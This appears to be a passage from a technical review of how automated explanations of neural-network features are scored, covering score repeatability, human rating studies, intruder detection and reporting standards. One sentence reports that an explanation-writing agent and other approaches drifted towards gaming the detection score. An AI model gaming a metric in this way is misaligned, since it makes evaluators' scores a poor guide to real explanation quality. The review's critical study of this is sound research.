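Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. Suppose three features get the scores in the first column below, and scoring them again gives one of the other two columns.

| Feature | First run | Repeat A | Repeat B |
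|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| College towns | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dates | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC with the first run | – | 0.96 | −0.33 |

The average is 0.5 in every repeat, but the worst feature ranks first in repeat B. Although a true share of variance can't be negative, the estimate is negative here because it subtracts the spread that noise alone would produce, which is larger than the spread between the features' averages.

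By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and an ICC of 0.75 or higher is good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
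| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Scores other than fuzzing repeat fairly well when the test texts stay the same and badly when they change. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Because similar explanations can get very different scores, comparing the explanations can't replace repeating the score.

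Small tests probably cause much of the problem. Each detection test had ten active and ten inactive passages. If a scorer rejects every inactive passage and accepts each active one with a probability of 0.25, its score averages 0.625, close to the reported 0.62. Chance alone would give that score a standard deviation of 0.07, more than the reported spread of 0.05 to 0.06 across Pythia features. With 100 active passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation due to chance would be about 0.02.

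The fuzzing results also call for caution because average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly above chance. Paulo and colleagues got medians of 0.76 and 0.81 for SAE features in other models. The wrong marks seem to have been inside active passages, as in EleutherAI's unsuccessful first version. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, the scores differ too little between features for the ICC to be high, even if fuzzing works well in general.

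### Stable averages, unstable rankings

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. But people often use these scores to pick a few features to steer with or study in detail, and those choices depend on how the features rank, not on the average. Van der Ben and colleagues compare the ten highest-scoring features from two runs by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. They then divide the result by its value for random lists, roughly $k/(2N-k)$ for lists of $k$ out of $N$ features, or 0.021 for ten out of 239.

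On Pythia, this ratio was 28 for simulation scores before and after rewording, but 0.8 for two random draws. The top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another no more than random lists would.

Averages weren't always stable either. These are the average scores for each draw:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
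| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

With 239 features for Pythia and 159 for Apertus, independent draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. The reported averages differ by up to 0.65, and those for the two unrelated models rise and fall together. Something in each draw must have affected all features alike. Perhaps the software reused its random seeds and so drew texts at the same ranks for every feature. The ICC counts such a shared shift as noise. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, removing the shift would raise the Pythia simulation value from −0.02 to only about 0.1, so the rankings would still be unreliable.

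This matters for the paper's main claim, that choices of method account for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE does. In the full breakdown, the design accounts for at most 3% of the variation in simulation scores and 15% in detection scores. However, people compare two SAEs by their averages over many features, and noise specific to single features mostly cancels out in those averages. A shift that affects a whole draw cancels only if both SAEs are scored on the same draws, which is an easy precaution.

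### When two corpora disagree

A low ICC between random draws is a fault of the evaluation, because nothing about the feature has changed, but a low ICC between corpora may reflect what the feature responds to. For example, one Pythia feature received an explanation about bacteria on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code, both with high simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79). The feature may well respond to a broader idea of infection, with each corpus containing one part of it. Different corpora also suggested different meanings for the same BERT neuron.

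Another feature looks less coherent. Its explanation was about products and technical processes on the Pile, with a simulation score of 0.81, and about "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, with a score of 0.44. The feature might behave differently on Wikipedia, or the explainer might have guessed badly. The experiment can't show which is true because it changed the explanation and the test texts together.

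Van der Ben and colleagues argue that noise must be part of the problem because scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which they consider similar. This is plausible given how much scores differed between random draws, although the Pile is more varied than C4. A better design would score each explanation on both corpora. If the Pile explanation does well on new Pile texts and badly on Wikipedia across several draws, the difference comes from the feature or the scope of the explanation.

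The study is narrow in scope, and van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge most of its limits. It covers one layer in each of two models, uses one scorer, and includes no raw neurons. Its passages are 32 tokens long, so it doesn't test whether scores are repeatable for units that depend on distant context. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it then scored. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while the ICCs for simulation and detection stayed at about 0.8 or above. The paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but the prompt has the scorer give one number per text, so the results may not apply to simulation as Bills and colleagues defined it.

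### Asking people about more than the top inputs

Repeating a score can't reveal a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Researchers usually check for such mistakes by asking people, but most human studies show only the inputs that activate the neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, uses crowd-sourced ratings to estimate the correlation between an image neuron's activation and a concept over a whole dataset. It cuts the estimated cost for 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. The 2025 preprint gave these figures as $108,000 and $720. The final study's method costs more because it used three raters and 180 images per explanation instead of two and 90, after estimating the raters' error rate at 23% rather than 13%.

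Sampling guided by SigLIP's rough labels cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and combining the raters' votes with Bayes' rule saves another factor of about three. The preprint had estimated factors of 30 and five.

The raters in *Beyond Top Activations* agreed poorly. Its supplement reports Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On ten test neurons with known classes, kappa was 0.40 for crowd workers and 0.77 for three of the paper's authors. In the main study it was 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other, partly because some explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", gave raters nothing to look for.

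Linear Explanations, the best of the five explanation methods, averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. It came first however the votes were combined, but the size of its lead depended on SigLIP. For the vision transformer's neurons, it scored 0.25 and the runner-up scored 0.16 when SigLIP's guesses were the starting point for Bayes' rule. With the same starting probability for every image, the scores were 0.10 and 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SigLIP helped both to write and to judge the explanations from the version of Linear Explanations used in the study.

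Using the method on text would require replacing SigLIP with a language model that can apply the explanation. For images, the benefit of guided sampling depended heavily on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. When SigLIP recognised it almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the relative error from 0.68 to 0.09. When SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was 0.27 with or without guidance. A language model that reads too little of the text to apply a contextual explanation would help about as little, and the fallback would be to sample by activation alone.

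Reading time is the other obstacle. Raters needed about 15 seconds for a page of 15 images, but a page of 15 text passages, each 250 tokens (about 190 words) long, would take around 12 minutes. With the same hourly pay and the same fees, 180 items and three raters would cost roughly $100 per explanation instead of $2.16, so human ratings of contextual explanations are realistic only for a small sample. Crowd workers may also be poorly suited to judging explanations that involve program code or grammar, since the supplement notes that they may favour simple descriptions over ones that need special knowledge.

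### Scoring a unit without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose judge how interpretable a unit is from example texts alone. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model is given five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the SAE feature, and the task is to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

People found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and 78% of the time for the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features were mostly a little lower and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns that people couldn't see.

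The human scores came from the paper's two authors, who know what SAE features tend to look like. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, but on only 40 features with three to five questions each. The passages also had marks on the active tokens, while the intruder had marks on random tokens, and such marks can give away an answer.

Paulo and Belrose also propose a cheaper test that uses a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages get similar vectors. For a new active passage $q$, they calculate

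$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

where $e_i^+$ are other active passages, $e_i^-$ are inactive ones and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. A positive value means that $q$ resembles the active passages more. An inactive passage gets the same calculation with the two groups exchanged, and an AUC summarises the results.

The various scores agreed with human intruder detection to different degrees:

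| Score | Correlation with human results |
|---|---|
| Example embedding, after fine-tuning | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, without fine-tuning | 0.42 |

Part of the difference between fuzzing and detection may come from format, because fuzzing and the human task both used marked tokens and detection didn't. The difference therefore doesn't establish that fuzzing is the better test of an explanation. The fine-tuned embedding model was trained on features that had scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so it may have learned to favour the same features as those tests.

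Intruder detection can help show whether a low score is due to the unit or its explanation, but it can't show whether a broad or a narrow explanation is correct. If a feature were active on "stop" only after "don't", anyone could easily find a random intruder just by noticing the word "stop".

To show how the pattern changes with activation strength, a variation of the test uses five passages that all activate the feature and asks which one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If a feature had one meaning at every strength, nobody could do better than guessing, which is right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a passage from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time. When most of the passages were weak and the intruder was strong, it was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An explanation written from the strongest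 activations may therefore describe only those, even when it scores well on them.

### Experts against automated explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations by human interpretability researchers with those from Delphi and from their own agent, on 27 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The experts could try out prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. Their explanations scored far below the automated ones on two of the three tests:

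| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better and that the scorer penalised them for being careful. The experts described weaker activations, exceptions and effects on the output, and a language model had trouble turning such qualified descriptions into yes-or-no answers.

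Their best example supports this. Delphi explained a feature as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Few inactive passages would contain the extra phrases, so a scorer that applied the longer explanation correctly could hardly have lost almost 40 points, and the scorer must have misapplied it.

Other examples are less clear. For one feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The expert may have been right, but detection tests inputs, so it is the wrong test for a claim about the output. For another feature, an explanation about non-standard uses of grammatical words scored 30.5%, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate when they tested it by hand. But nobody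 outside the project judged the explanations, and the project set its own criteria for a good one.

The near tie on embedding scores is weak support for the experts, because embedding scores agreed poorly with simulation scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. A bias toward short explanations doesn't explain the gap by itself. When van der Ben and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, detection scores fell on Apertus and barely changed on Pythia. Rewording explanations also made little difference to detection scores in their study, but a model wrote all the paraphrases, so the result doesn't show how an expert's writing style affects scores.

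The agent also had the advantage of being able to score its drafts and revise them. In one case it tried 45 rewordings for a gain of 2%. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the score. The study shows that detection can reward an explanation's style over its content, at least for some features, but it doesn't establish that the experts' explanations were better overall.

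Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features themselves limit how high the scores can go. The best score averaged 91.6% for features whose activation fell mostly on one token, compared with 76.7% for the most diffuse features. The experts' low scores don't support this suggestion, because if the scorer misreads an explanation, the score doesn't measure how well the feature could be explained. A fairer comparison would give people both explanations and the same detection items. If people did better with the experts' versions while the language model did worse, the problem would clearly be the scorer.

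### How much to repeat, and what to report

The ICC gives an estimate of how many draws to average. If one draw has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $m$ draws has a reliability of

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. With van der Ben and colleagues' values for Pythia, averaging five draws raises the ICC from 0.18 to 0.52 for detection and from 0.35 to 0.73 for fuzzing. Getting detection to 0.75 would take 14 draws of the same size. When the ICC is zero or below, as it was for simulation, the formula predicts no improvement from more draws, and the evaluator should look for a fault such as a shift shared by all features. Enlarging each test may take fewer resources than repeating it, since one draw with 100 active passages contains as many as ten draws of ten.

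Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation on several random draws before interpreting it. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or a top-ten overlap less than twice the chance level, as a warning. Their reporting checklist covers the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It leaves out the scorer, even though the choice of scorer can change a score as much as the choice of explainer. The numbers below are a reasonable minimum based on the evidence so far, not an established standard.

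| What to vary | Minimum | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts, with the explanation fixed | Five draws | Average, spread and ICC; number of active and inactive texts per draw |
| Explanation, with the test texts fixed | Three attempts | Spread between attempts, and how the final one was chosen |
| Corpus | Two | A separate score for each, including explanations from one corpus scored on the other |
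| Scorer | Two models from different developers | Both scores, model versions, prompts and the length of text shown |
| Human check | About 50 explanations, two raters each | Agreement between raters, and between raters and each scorer |

Fifty explanations are enough for a rough check: with that many, a correlation of 0.8 between human and automated scores has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.88. The raters should judge the same items as the scorer, with the same amount of earlier text, and shouldn't know who or what wrote each explanation. If the budget doesn't cover everything, the second scorer matters most for long or heavily qualified explanations, and the extra draws matter most when someone plans to select individual units by their scores.
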